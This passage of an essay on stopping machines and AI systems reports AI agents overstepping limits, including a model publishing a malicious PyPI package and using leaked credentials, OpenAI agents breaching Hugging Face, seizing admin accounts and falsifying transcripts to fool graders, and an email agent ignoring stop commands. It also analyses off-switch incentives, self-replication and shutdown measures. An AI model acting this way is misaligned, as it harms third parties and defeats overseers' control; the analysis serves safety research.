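Cutting a server's power does not stop a write it has already sent. In an incident at the software company GitHub, a network delayed data packets for about 90 seconds (Kleppmann, 2016). A server could therefore send a write and lose power, and the write might still reach storage more than a minute later.

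His remedy is to number each grant of permission and have the storage check the numbers, which he calls fencing tokens. His example has two clients, programs that use the same storage:

1. Client 1 obtains the lock and receives the number 33. The lock is a lease, so it expires after a set time.
2. Client 1 pauses for a long time, perhaps while its software clears out unused memory. The lease expires during the pause.
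3. Client 2 obtains the lock and receives the number 34.
4. Client 2 sends a write with the number 34. The storage carries it out and keeps 34 as the highest number so far.
5. Client 1 resumes and sends its own write with the number 33, although its lease has expired.
6. The storage compares 33 with 34 and rejects the write.

The result is the same if client 1 sent its write before losing power but the network didn't deliver it until step 5. Nobody has to reach client 1 or know whether it is still running.

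The lease check has to take place where the write arrives. Kleppmann explains that it isn't enough for client 1 to check its lease just before writing, because the pause can fall between the check and the write. The network can also delay a write that client 1 sent while its lease was still valid.

The method works only if the numbers always increase and the storage checks them. Kleppmann criticises one locking scheme, Redlock, partly because it has no way to produce such numbers. Redlock's designer published a rebuttal, and Kleppmann stood by his conclusions. Hazelcast, a maker of data-management software, includes a lock with fencing tokens in its product, but the outside service that receives the requests still has to reject those with old tokens.

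In the simple version, the storage still accepts client 1's delayed write if it arrives after client 2 has obtained the lock but before client 2 has written anything, because the storage has not yet received a number higher than 33. Client 2 may already have read the file and be about to overwrite that change. Client 2 can prevent this by registering the number 34 with the storage before reading anything.

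Fencing rejects late commands from a machine that someone has already decided to stop. A trading venue could not have used it to reject Knight's orders on its own initiative, because they were new orders from a member whose access nobody had yet withdrawn.

### The package that Claude Mythos 5 published

A program on someone else's computer can be harder to stop than a late command, because it may keep running without the machine that produced it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes an example. The company had been testing whether its AI models could break into the computers of fictional organisations. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

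During one test, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic later concluded that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to examine them. One company's scanner leaked access credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

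PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically. Anthropic reported in July that the package had been available for roughly one hour. Its later assessment gave about 90 minutes, which a correction on 10 September changed to less than an hour. Anthropic had no part in the removal, because it discovered the incident only on 24 July, while reviewing its records. It had begun the review after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had broken into the company Hugging Face.

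PyPI most likely removed the package well before the model stopped. Anthropic's timeline shows that the model had published it by about action 1,450 and continued to action 1,881, when the session timed out while the model was preparing another package. The runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so at an even pace the last 431 actions would have taken roughly two to eight hours.

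An earlier shutdown would have prevented only part of the harm. If someone had cut off the model immediately after it published the package, the package would still have stayed on PyPI until the registry removed it, and the same 15 systems could have installed it. But the cut-off would have protected the database, because the model needed to take further steps to use the leaked credentials.

Removing a package from the registry also does not delete copies already installed or make a leaked password useless. The owner of each system has to do that, and must first know about the problem. On 27 July, Anthropic notified the three organisations that its models had broken into. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

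The damage might have been much worse if the package had reached ordinary users instead of companies looking for malware, so the incident is weak evidence of how much harm such a program typically does. It is better evidence that a program can start running on strangers' computers within an hour, long before its maker knows it exists.

### Revoking, cancelling and recalling

If a machine's effects can continue after it stops, cutting its power is not enough. The operator must also cancel its pending commands, recall any programs it has placed elsewhere, and revoke its credentials so that other systems refuse requests that arrive after the shutdown.

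A trading program that is still running can send new orders faster than people can cancel the old ones, so the operator should stop it, or have the trading venues refuse its orders, before cancelling what remains. When a machine has left something in an unsafe physical state, the operator often has to correct that before cutting the power, because correcting it takes power. For a machine that both moves things and sends commands, the operator may have to cut off its network access and credentials first, keep the motors running until everything is back in a safe position, and then cut the power. This is possible only if the builder has given these functions separate power supplies and the motors still obey a trustworthy controller.

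None of this works without a record of what the machine has started. For each command or program, the record should list the recipient, the identity the machine used and how to cancel or remove it. The machine should make each entry before it acts, because a power cut between the action and the entry would leave an effect that nobody knows about. The record also has to be kept outside the machine, or it may become inaccessible when the machine is shut off. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that preparations for recovering from large AI failures have to begin before the failure.

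Knight recorded its trades, but the 33 Account mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not use the account to trace the fault quickly. Article 12's requirement to identify the algorithm behind every order addresses this weakness.

Anthropic had detailed records, but a very large number of them. Its first review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. That review missed a set of records in which a model also had internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident there, which had happened the previous January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An automatic first pass selected 9.2 million of them for an AI model to review more closely. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Such a search can help find victims months later, but it is much too slow to help recall a package that strangers install within the hour.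 For that, the operator needs a short list of outside actions that the system has kept up to date from the beginning.

Even a perfect record of what the machine did leaves out how other people reacted to it. While SMARS was distorting prices, some investors traded on worse or better terms than they otherwise would have. Cancelling Knight's remaining orders could not reverse those trades.

If an effect cannot be reversed, the builder can still limit how much of it the machine produces before it stops. Knight had assigned the 33 Account a limit of $2 million but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. At the average rate that morning, the unwanted positions would have reached $2 million in less than a second. An automatic block at that point would have left Knight with about one three-thousandth of the positions it had to close.

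## Cutting off an AI system

An AI agent has several parts, which often run in different places. The model is a very large file of numbers, and specialised chips, usually in a data centre, use it to produce text. A separate program, which may run on an ordinary computer, turns some of the text into actions, such as deleting a message or opening a web page, and sends the results back to the model. To act on other people's systems, the agent also needs accounts and passwords.

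If people withhold any one of these, the agent can no longer do its work, so they can cut it off at more points than they can a table saw. But a company may run thousands of agents at once, and cutting off one can leave the rest running.

### Six places to cut

The table lists the main cut-off points from narrowest to broadest. The speeds are rough and are measured from when someone has decided to act and has the access to do it.

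| Cut-off point | Speed | What it stops | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Seconds to minutes, though some passes work until they expire | The agent's access to particular accounts, while the agent itself keeps running | Other programs that share the same credentials |
| Process (one running program) | Under a second | One copy of the agent | Usually nothing |
| Network | Seconds to minutes | The agent's traffic over that connection, but not its calculations | Everyone else's traffic over the same connection |
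| Server | Seconds | Every copy on that server | All other programs on the server |
| Building | Seconds with an emergency button, longer for an orderly shutdown | Every copy in the room or building | Every other service that runs there |
| Grid | Hours or days, until backup supplies run out | Eventually, every data centre in the area | Homes and businesses on the same lines, which go dark first |

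Revoking a credential requires knowing which one the agent is using and whether it holds any others, while cutting the power to a building requires knowing only that the agent is running inside. Broader cuts therefore require less knowledge, but they harm more bystanders, and people will hesitate longer before making them.

Stopping a process or server may also shut an agent down for only a few seconds. Data centres run scheduling software that starts a replacement whenever a program or server stops, because the cause is normally a fault. An operator who wants the agent to stay off has to cancel its job in the scheduler as well as stop the running copy.

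In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, lost control of an AI agent she had connected to her inbox. The agent was built with OpenClaw, a program that lets a model act on its user's computer and accounts. Yue had told the agent to ask for confirmation before doing anything. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she said the agent lost this instruction during context compaction, in which software replaces a long record of the agent's work with a shorter one. The agent began deleting her email and kept going when she told it to stop. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote in a post quoted in PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* (2026).

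The published accounts are based on Yue's posts and differ about the damage. The AI-written summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says the agent deleted hundreds of emails, whereas the AI Incident Database says only that the agent tried to delete them. Both say she could not stop the agent remotely and had to go to the computer.

Yue noticed the fault and decided to act almost at once. Most of her delay came from getting to the machine, as it did for the railway staff in Ohio. A message telling an agent to stop is a normal control, because it works only if the agent obeys. Revoking the agent's access to the mail account would have been a real cut-off, and she might have been able to do that from her phone.

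### The power supply of a data centre

Cutting the power to a data centre is harder than cutting it to a Mac mini, because engineers design data centres to keep running through a power cut. Mains electricity passes through switches and transformers to an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries with electronics that keep the voltage steady. If the mains fails, the batteries power the servers without interruption, typically for several minutes. Diesel generators usually start within a minute, and an automatic switch connects them. They can often run for a day or more on the fuel stored at the site, and for longer if lorries bring more.

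Large sites often have two such chains, so the servers keep running if one fails. Some AI data centres also generate much of their own electricity with gas turbines.

If a utility disconnects a data centre at noon on Monday and the site has 48 hours of diesel, the servers will run until about noon on Wednesday. Any house on the same line without a battery will lose power on Monday. To stop the servers sooner, someone has to cut the supply between the batteries and the servers, or shut down both the batteries and the generators.

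Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button, intended mainly for fires and electrocution. It disconnects the equipment from both the mains and the batteries, and normally stops the air conditioning too. The charge stored in a server's power supply then lasts for some hundredths of a second, so the server stops almost immediately, unlike a train or a reactor. The loss of cooling does little harm, because the servers have stopped producing heat.

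In machine builders' terms, the button makes a category 0 stop. Programs lose unsaved work, databases may need repair, and staff can take hours or days to restore everything. Operators often cover the button because people have pressed it by mistake. The equivalent of a category 1 stop is an orderly shutdown, in which programs save their work and close before the power goes off. This disrupts other users less, but it takes minutes and depends on the software carrying out the shutdown command, which the operator may no longer trust it to do.

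For a data centre, the third premise of the switch-off argument mostly concerns the people who rely on its computers. Cutting power to a building that only trains and tests models causes little trouble outside the company, but if the building also runs a hospital's records or a city's emergency calls, those services need a replacement first.

Cutting the power also leaves the model's file intact on the disks. The system stays in its safe state only as long as nobody restarts it, so the operator has to control access to the stored copies as well as the electricity.

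### Why large models are easier to cut off

Barnett and colleagues consider an AI system confined to data centres relatively straightforward to shut down, and the size of the largest models supports their view. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so such a model needs at least 13 chips, and in practice two servers with eight chips each. Each server can draw about 10 kilowatts. Few people have such servers at home, and companies that rent out thousands of them know where they are.

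A model spread over 13 chips also stops if it loses any one of them, at least until the software restarts it on others. Training a large model is even more vulnerable, because it uses thousands of chips for weeks or months.

This argument depends on the model's size, however. Many smaller models run on a laptop, and their developers have published the files for anyone to download. Those developers cannot cut off the downloaded copies.

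### How long OpenAI took to stop its agents

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, should have been an easy case for resource denial. The attacking agents were running on computers that OpenAI controlled, in a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI could stop the test at any time, and no customers depended on it.

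OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both appeared on 26 August. METR wrote its account with a researcher from Redwood Research; both organisations study risks from AI. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so the times at which OpenAI stopped anything come from the company's own account.

According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to have no contact with one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and METR concludes that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. All times in the table are in UTC.

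| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI notices agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run; the on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over an internal server; OpenAI takes it offline and revokes their credentials |
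| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first discloses internal data to an agent |
| 12 July | Many of the agents' runs end |
| 13 July, 00:54 | Agents copy more of Hugging Face's data, in the last step against the company that OpenAI lists |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that it has had a security incident |
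| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about unusual activity on an internal system |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and blocks the test completely |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work with the family of models involved |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
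| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family |

OpenAI began stopping the runs eight and a half days after the first disclosure of data, and more than six days after the attack ended. The attack faded after many runs finished on 12 July, and METR does not know why they finished then. Stopping the runs therefore did not help Hugging Face, but it ended a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

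People had time to stop the agents, which had been on the internet for more than three days before they obtained anything from Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had also seen related behaviour six weeks earlier. If the company had noticed the trouble on 8 July, it could have discussed it and still stopped the runs in time. Nearly all the delay was in detection, as it was in Wiener's bottle factory, and some of it came from the decision on 27 June to let a run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

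On 19 July, by contrast, the agents did what the responders were trying to prevent before anyone stopped them. After the alert at 12:03, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They then took full control of a server and created an administrator account. At 17:34 one of them completed the task that the test had set. The first stop came at 17:37, three minutes after the task was completed and almost three hours too late to protect the secrets.

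OpenAI also had trouble with the first premise. Although it owned the hardware and nobody outside the company obstructed it, it found one last version of the model ten days after it had started stopping runs. It had to trace every program using any model in the family, including related models under other names, which took a long time.

The earlier agents had also left material behind when their runs ended, including a stolen signing key in shared storage. On 19 July, agents using a different model found the key and used it to make themselves administrators. Ending a run does not disable such a key, so staff have to change it, just as someone had to remove the package that Claude Mythos 5 left on a public registry.

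OpenAI eventually cut the agents off at several of the points in the earlier table and, judging from its account, did not need to cut the power to a building. It blocked the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and temporarily blocked all outgoing network traffic from the research systems. It also moved the models' files to restricted storage, deleted the available copies from their old locations, and began changing the keys that protect them.

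### The 30-minute rule

A year earlier, RAND, an American research organisation, had asked developers to prepare for such a case. Its *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommended "rapid and flexible" containment measures.

After the attack, OpenAI extended its automatic monitoring of chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something worrying, and it pages them at any hour for the most serious alerts. If the safety, security and research teams are paged and cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

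On 27 June, responders investigated an odd pattern, and the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. Under the new rule, uncertainty is enough reason to pause. If the alarm is false, the company loses a few hours of testing, which is minor compared with a break-in at another company. The same rule would suit a reactor's cooling pumps poorly, because an unnecessary stop there can cause an accident.

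Staff also need to find the right thing to pause, and a deadline for the decision does not help them do that. On 19 July the alert concerned an internal system, and responders connected it with ExploitGym only later. OpenAI is therefore developing tools to halt tests across the company by type of work, agent or task. It is also working on a system that ends a test automatically if the people it pages do not respond within a short time. Much like the alerter on a locomotive, this system is a dead man's switch that checks whether staff are paying attention.

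OpenAI also claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, had it been running in July. If so, the 30-minute rule would have left ample time. The claim is plausible because the agents often wrote openly in their notes about what they were doing, but OpenAI is judging its own system against an incident it has already studied, and METR did not check the claim. A page also helps only if people act on it, and in June and early July they had alerts but let the tests continue or resume.

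A monitor also needs a truthful record. METR found small falsifications by agents in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. The agents were trying to fool the scoring system by making it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two findings may concern different records, but anyone who connects a monitor to an off-switch needs to know which record the monitor reads.

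### Whether a model can keep itself running elsewhere

OpenAI could cut its agents off because the models ran on its own chips. It would lose that ability if a model ran on hardware OpenAI did not control. To keep running there without help, the model would need a copy of its weights, enough suitable chips, and money or stolen access to keep using them after people had started looking for it.

A large model's file takes a long time to transfer. A terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second and more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. A developer can gain time to notice a theft by limiting outgoing traffic from where it stores the model.

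In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute used a set of tasks called RepliBench to test the skills a model would need to copy itself. Models could already do many of the tasks, such as renting computers from a cloud provider, but had more trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models of the time were not a credible threat when it came to replicating themselves, but were improving fast.

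The events of July 2026 show that newer models have more of these skills outside the laboratory. OpenAI reports that its agents found leaked credentials on the internet, took control of someone else's rented computer, used it to relay their requests, and stored files in a stranger's account. The models themselves kept running at OpenAI, so if OpenAI had stopped its runs on 10 July, the outside computers would have had no requests to relay.

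A capable model could therefore plausibly get a foothold on other people's machines. There is much less evidence that a very large one could run there for weeks. It would need whole servers full of costly chips, and their owners would probably notice. Smaller models are less constrained, and so is any model with a human accomplice who has the right hardware. These estimates may soon be out of date, because models have been improving at the skills involved and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer chips.

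### Finding the hardware

If a model did escape, somebody would first have to find the machines it was running on. Barnett and colleagues suggest, for example, tracing its internet address or looking for telltale patterns in text it produces. In their optimistic scenario, it has reached only a few easy-to-find data centres. In their pessimistic one, many copies run on personal computers or on a botnet, a network of computers that an intruder controls without their owners' knowledge. Barnett and colleagues warn that finding every copy might be "effectively impossible" in that case.

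Much of the preparation consists of knowing where the chips are before anything happens. Barnett and colleagues rate how ready each measure is for use:

- Tracking shipments through chip makers and distributors, and inspecting data centres periodically, are both at high readiness, meaning that no technical obstacle stands in the way.
- Bringing AI chips together in a small number of registered data centres is at medium readiness, because it would take considerable effort.
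- Chips that report their own location are at low readiness, like chips that need a licence to run.

They want international tracking to begin soon, because every chip that leaves the factory unrecorded makes it harder. A register also helps only with the chips on it. They rate monitoring and restriction of ordinary computers at low readiness, and in one of their plans they hope that governments can leave these machines alone.

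Another approach is to make it harder for an escaped system to obtain resources. Cloud companies, financial services and websites that hire freelancers could check who their customers are, or at least that they are human. Barnett and colleagues also mention publicity campaigns that ask people not to cooperate with such a system. Suppliers can refuse to serve the system without anyone knowing where it is running. However, it could still buy from a supplier that doesn't check, or avoid the checks altogether by stealing access.

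### Last resorts against an AI that has spread worldwide

If there are too many copies to find one by one, the remaining methods have to work on all of them at once. Vermeer (2025) examines three such methods for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He assumes that the system is spreading around the world and threatens human survival or the continuity of the US government, since nothing less would justify the damage these methods would cause. He considers only what the United States might do alone and at short notice.

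The first method is an electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces a burst of energy that induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. At its peak strength, the pulse would put 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long. But a building with metal walls and no windows weakens it tenfold, and data centres may be among the better-protected buildings. The strongest part of the pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. About 150 would cover a tenth of the world's land.

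Other nuclear powers could not tell these explosions from the start of a nuclear war, and might respond as if one had begun. The pulse might also do more damage to the electricity grid than to well-shielded computers, leaving people without power while the AI recovered from backups. Vermeer finds the method highly unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances, and thinks it may not be viable at all.

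He then considers shutting down the internet, which would stop the copies from spreading and coordinating but would not remove them. There are three ways to attempt it:

- **Routing.** Networks constantly tell each other which addresses they can reach. If all the largest providers withdrew these announcements together, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. The US government would have to control almost all of them at the same moment, and most are probably abroad.
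- **The name directory.** The domain name system converts a website's name into a numerical address. Twelve organisations run its root servers, nine of them based in the United States, so Vermeer considers this perhaps the more tractable option. Stored copies of the directory would keep most lookups working for about a day, however, and a capable AI could simply use the numbers. As he puts it, "DNS is a solution to a human problem".
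- **Cables and exchanges.** Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and certain groups of undersea cables would disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private cables and smaller exchanges would carry some of the rest, so the traffic would slow down without stopping.

In the worm simulations by Moore and colleagues, a fast worm needed 0.3 percent of the paths to get past the filters. A slow connection would hinder an AI with large files to copy more than it hinders a worm, but short messages between copies would still get through. People would have to organise the search for those copies without the internet, while payments, industrial control systems and emergency services were failing.

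The third method is to release specialised AI tools against the rogue system. One kind, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. The other kind would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Both could be targeted more precisely than a nuclear explosion, but Vermeer regards them as speculative. They might fail against a sophisticated AI or get out of control themselves.

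He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide, and that governments should plan together in advance and focus on prevention. Officials who have rehearsed such a crisis seem to agree on the need for planning. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which players had to recommend a US response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players wanted a response plan in place before such a crisis.

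Vermeer excludes local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, from his comparison. His only comment on them is that where people can identify specific targets, cutting the power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse.

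## Machines that take the off-switch into account

The fifth premise of the switch-off argument is that no machine acts on the prospect of losing its power or fuel. The runaway train in Ohio fits this premise because, although it was hard to stop, it did nothing to make itself harder to stop.

The premise holds for some very capable software. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing AI from DeepMind. MuZero has no information about the people who could shut it down and cannot interfere with them, so whether it stops depends only on what they do. The premise is in doubt for a system that has such information, can interfere, and plans its actions to reach a goal. Researchers often write that such a system "wants" or "prefers" something. Thornley explains that this need only mean the system acts as if it did, much as MuZero acts as if it wanted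 to checkmate its opponent.

### Why almost any goal might lead a system to avoid shutdown

A robot sent for coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling the off-switch helps it fetch the coffee, even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up this argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", a line that *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes. Russell applies the same reasoning to curing cancer and calculating the digits of pi.

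The argument holds only if the robot gains more than it loses by disabling the switch. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 100 points by the robot's own measure, with a 5 percent chance someone will switch it off first. Disabling the switch is then worth 5 points. The robot has no reason to do it if it takes time or effort worth more than 5 points, or if the robot's goal includes a large penalty for tampering.

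The argument also assumes that the system chooses actions by their expected results. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) accepts this assumption for the sake of discussion, but notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule.

Claims about "almost any goal" rest partly on mathematical work by Turner and colleagues on what an agent would do under most of the goals it might have. Suppose a system can either shut down or go on to one of nine other outcomes, and someone ranks all ten at random. Shutdown comes top only one time in ten, so in the other nine cases the system does better by staying on. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that what happens under most goals is weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave, and argues that feasible technical solutions could remove the threat.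 The first objection seems right as far as it goes, since developers do not pick goals at random. But the coffee example requires only a goal that the system must keep working to achieve, and developers do pick such goals.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine would have reason to leave its off-switch alone. In the game, a robot considering an action has three choices: it can act at once, bypassing human control; it can switch itself off; or it can defer, proposing the action and waiting for a person to either approve it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

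Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the person always judges correctly, the choices compare as follows:

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring to the person is the robot's best choice because the person stops only bad actions, which would not have served the robot's aim of doing the person good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with this aim never does worse by deferring to a person who judges correctly, and does strictly better if it is unsure whether its action would be good or bad.

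People make mistakes, however. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 10e = 6 − 10e

At e = 0.4 this equals 2, the value of acting at once. If the person errs more often than that, the robot does better by bypassing the switch.

The more confident the robot is, the less often the person can be wrong if deferring is to be the better choice. If the robot puts the chance that the action is good at 0.95, acting at once is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10e, where e is the chance that the person errs. Deferring is then better only if the person errs less than 5 percent of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, deferring is better only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot's own best guess. A robot that is wrongly certain the action is good will therefore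 act without deferring, even when its supervisor is careful.

Sometimes the robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off-switch.

Their own model of human error is more realistic than a fixed e, because people in it err mainly when little is at stake. The robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its gain from deferring, compared with the better of its other two choices, is

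Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

- π is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead.
- E[π′] is how steeply, on average, π rises with the action's true value. It is a rough measure of the person's judgement.
- Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess.

The more uncertain the robot is, the more it gains by deferring. But making it as uncertain as possible would also make it bad at choosing what to propose. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

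### A slow off-switch

The robot in the game waits for an answer, so it does no harm before the person decides. In practice, people often press an off-switch after the machine has started. The following extension of the example, which is not from the published work on the game, covers that case.

Suppose the robot begins the action but leaves the switch working, and a fraction d of the loss from a bad action occurs before the stop takes effect. If the person never errs, this is worth

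0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10d = 6 − 4d

With an instant stop (d = 0), the value is 6, as before. If half the loss occurs before the machine stops, the value is 4. If the whole loss occurs first (d = 1), as when the timing inequality fails, the value is 2, the same as acting with no switch.

The robot never does worse by leaving a slow switch alone if keeping it has no downside, but the benefit of keeping it shrinks as d rises. At d = 0.9, a working switch is worth only 0.4 points more to the robot than no switch, so if delays or interruptions from keeping it lose the robot half a point, the robot does better by disabling it. A faster switch limits the damage and also gives a cooperative machine more reason to keep it.

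### When a cooperative machine still bypasses the switch

Neth gives two further reasons why a robot might not defer. The first is that it might not value learning. The game's result depends on the principle that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, which holds only for certain kinds of agent. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information because it could be misleading. An agent that is not certain it will draw the right conclusions from what it learns may also avoid it, and no computer can always update its beliefs perfectly.

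His other reason is that the robot may misread the person. In his example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking is worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. If Rob asks first, Alice has a 90 percent chance of approving, and a booking she approves is worth 45 on average, so asking has an expected value of 40.5. That half-point advantage disappears if Rob mistakes "yes" for "no", or the reverse, just over 1 percent of the time.

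The machine may also have information that the person lacks. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that this can make bypassing the switch optimal even if the person is perfectly rational and the machine has exactly the same aims. In their example, an AI assistant has a program that will delete some files for a user. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the program is of the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely:

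| User's system | Older program | Newer program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to decide without knowing the type of program. She refuses to run version 1.0, because the average of its possible payoffs, +3 and −5, is negative, and she agrees to run version 2.0. The expected value is 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older type of program without asking, since that type can do little harm, and asks only about the newer type. But the user then loses control of half the cases.

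If the assistant tells her which program it has, she can make every decision herself, and the expected value rises to 2. However, Garber and colleagues prove that a machine can defer less with a limited channel of communication than with none, and that giving the person more information can also make it defer less. Designers therefore cannot assume that partial improvements in reporting will help.

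Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit. In their game, the robot can learn about the person's interests only from the person's decision. If it could learn about them in another way, it might disable the switch, gather that information, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Ryan Carey, who showed that a robot with wrong starting assumptions about people's values or rationality can resist correction even within this framework.

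### Requirements for a system that accepts shutdown

A year before the off-switch game, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, doubted that uncertainty would be enough to make an AI corrigible, meaning that it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or turn it off. They imagined an AI that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. The AI might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

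As a test case they took the shutdown problem, which is to design a system with a shutdown button that meets five requirements:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It does not try to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It does not press the button itself or cause others to press it.
4. It builds other systems, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
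5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Without the fourth requirement, a system could stop on command but leave its work to a copy that does not stop. The assumption that a machine's effects end when it is shut off would then be false.

A natural first attempt gives the system one score for doing its normal work and another for shutting down when someone presses the button, but this can give it a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose normal work is worth 100, shutting down is worth 60, and the chance of a press is 50 percent, so the system's expected score is 80. If deceiving its operators cut that chance to 10 percent but reduced the value of its normal work by 5 points, its expected score would rise to 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5. If shutting down were worth 140 instead, the system would gain by getting people to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

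The two scores therefore have to balance, and they must stay balanced as circumstances change. A method called utility indifference does this by adding a correction, f, to the score for shutting down:

f = E[normal score if nobody presses] − E[shutdown score if somebody presses]

The system's expected score is then the same either way, so it will not give up any of that score to change the chance of a press. But Soares and colleagues show that the correction also removes its reason to meet the fourth requirement. Suppose the system is writing software for the heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines halt safely on a shutdown signal would take a little extra work. If it skips that work, its shutdown score falls, but f rises to compensate, so it will not do even the slightest extra work to make the machines stoppable.

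The correction can even lead the system to press its own button. In one example, the system scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score from watching the toss is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, when the normal score is 10, and the correction makes the score after a press 10 as well. Building the arm therefore raises the expected score to 10, although it doesn't affect the coin.

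It is also unclear what the system should do when it shuts down. If it is halfway through putting up a building, giving up control of every crane at once could endanger people nearby, but taking the building down would keep parts of the system running for hours or days. Machine builders face a similar choice between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first.

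### Making harmless shutdown part of the definition

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, include the effects of the shutdown in their definition of a controllable system. They measure outcomes by their value to the person, with zero as a neutral level, and set three conditions:

- Obedience: the system, along with any subagents it has created, shuts down whenever the person asks.
- Vigilance: the person asks for a shutdown whenever, on the information available, it would be better than letting the system continue. The system has to make sure of this, so it cannot hide what the person needs to know.
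- Caution: shutting the system down has an expected value of at least zero.

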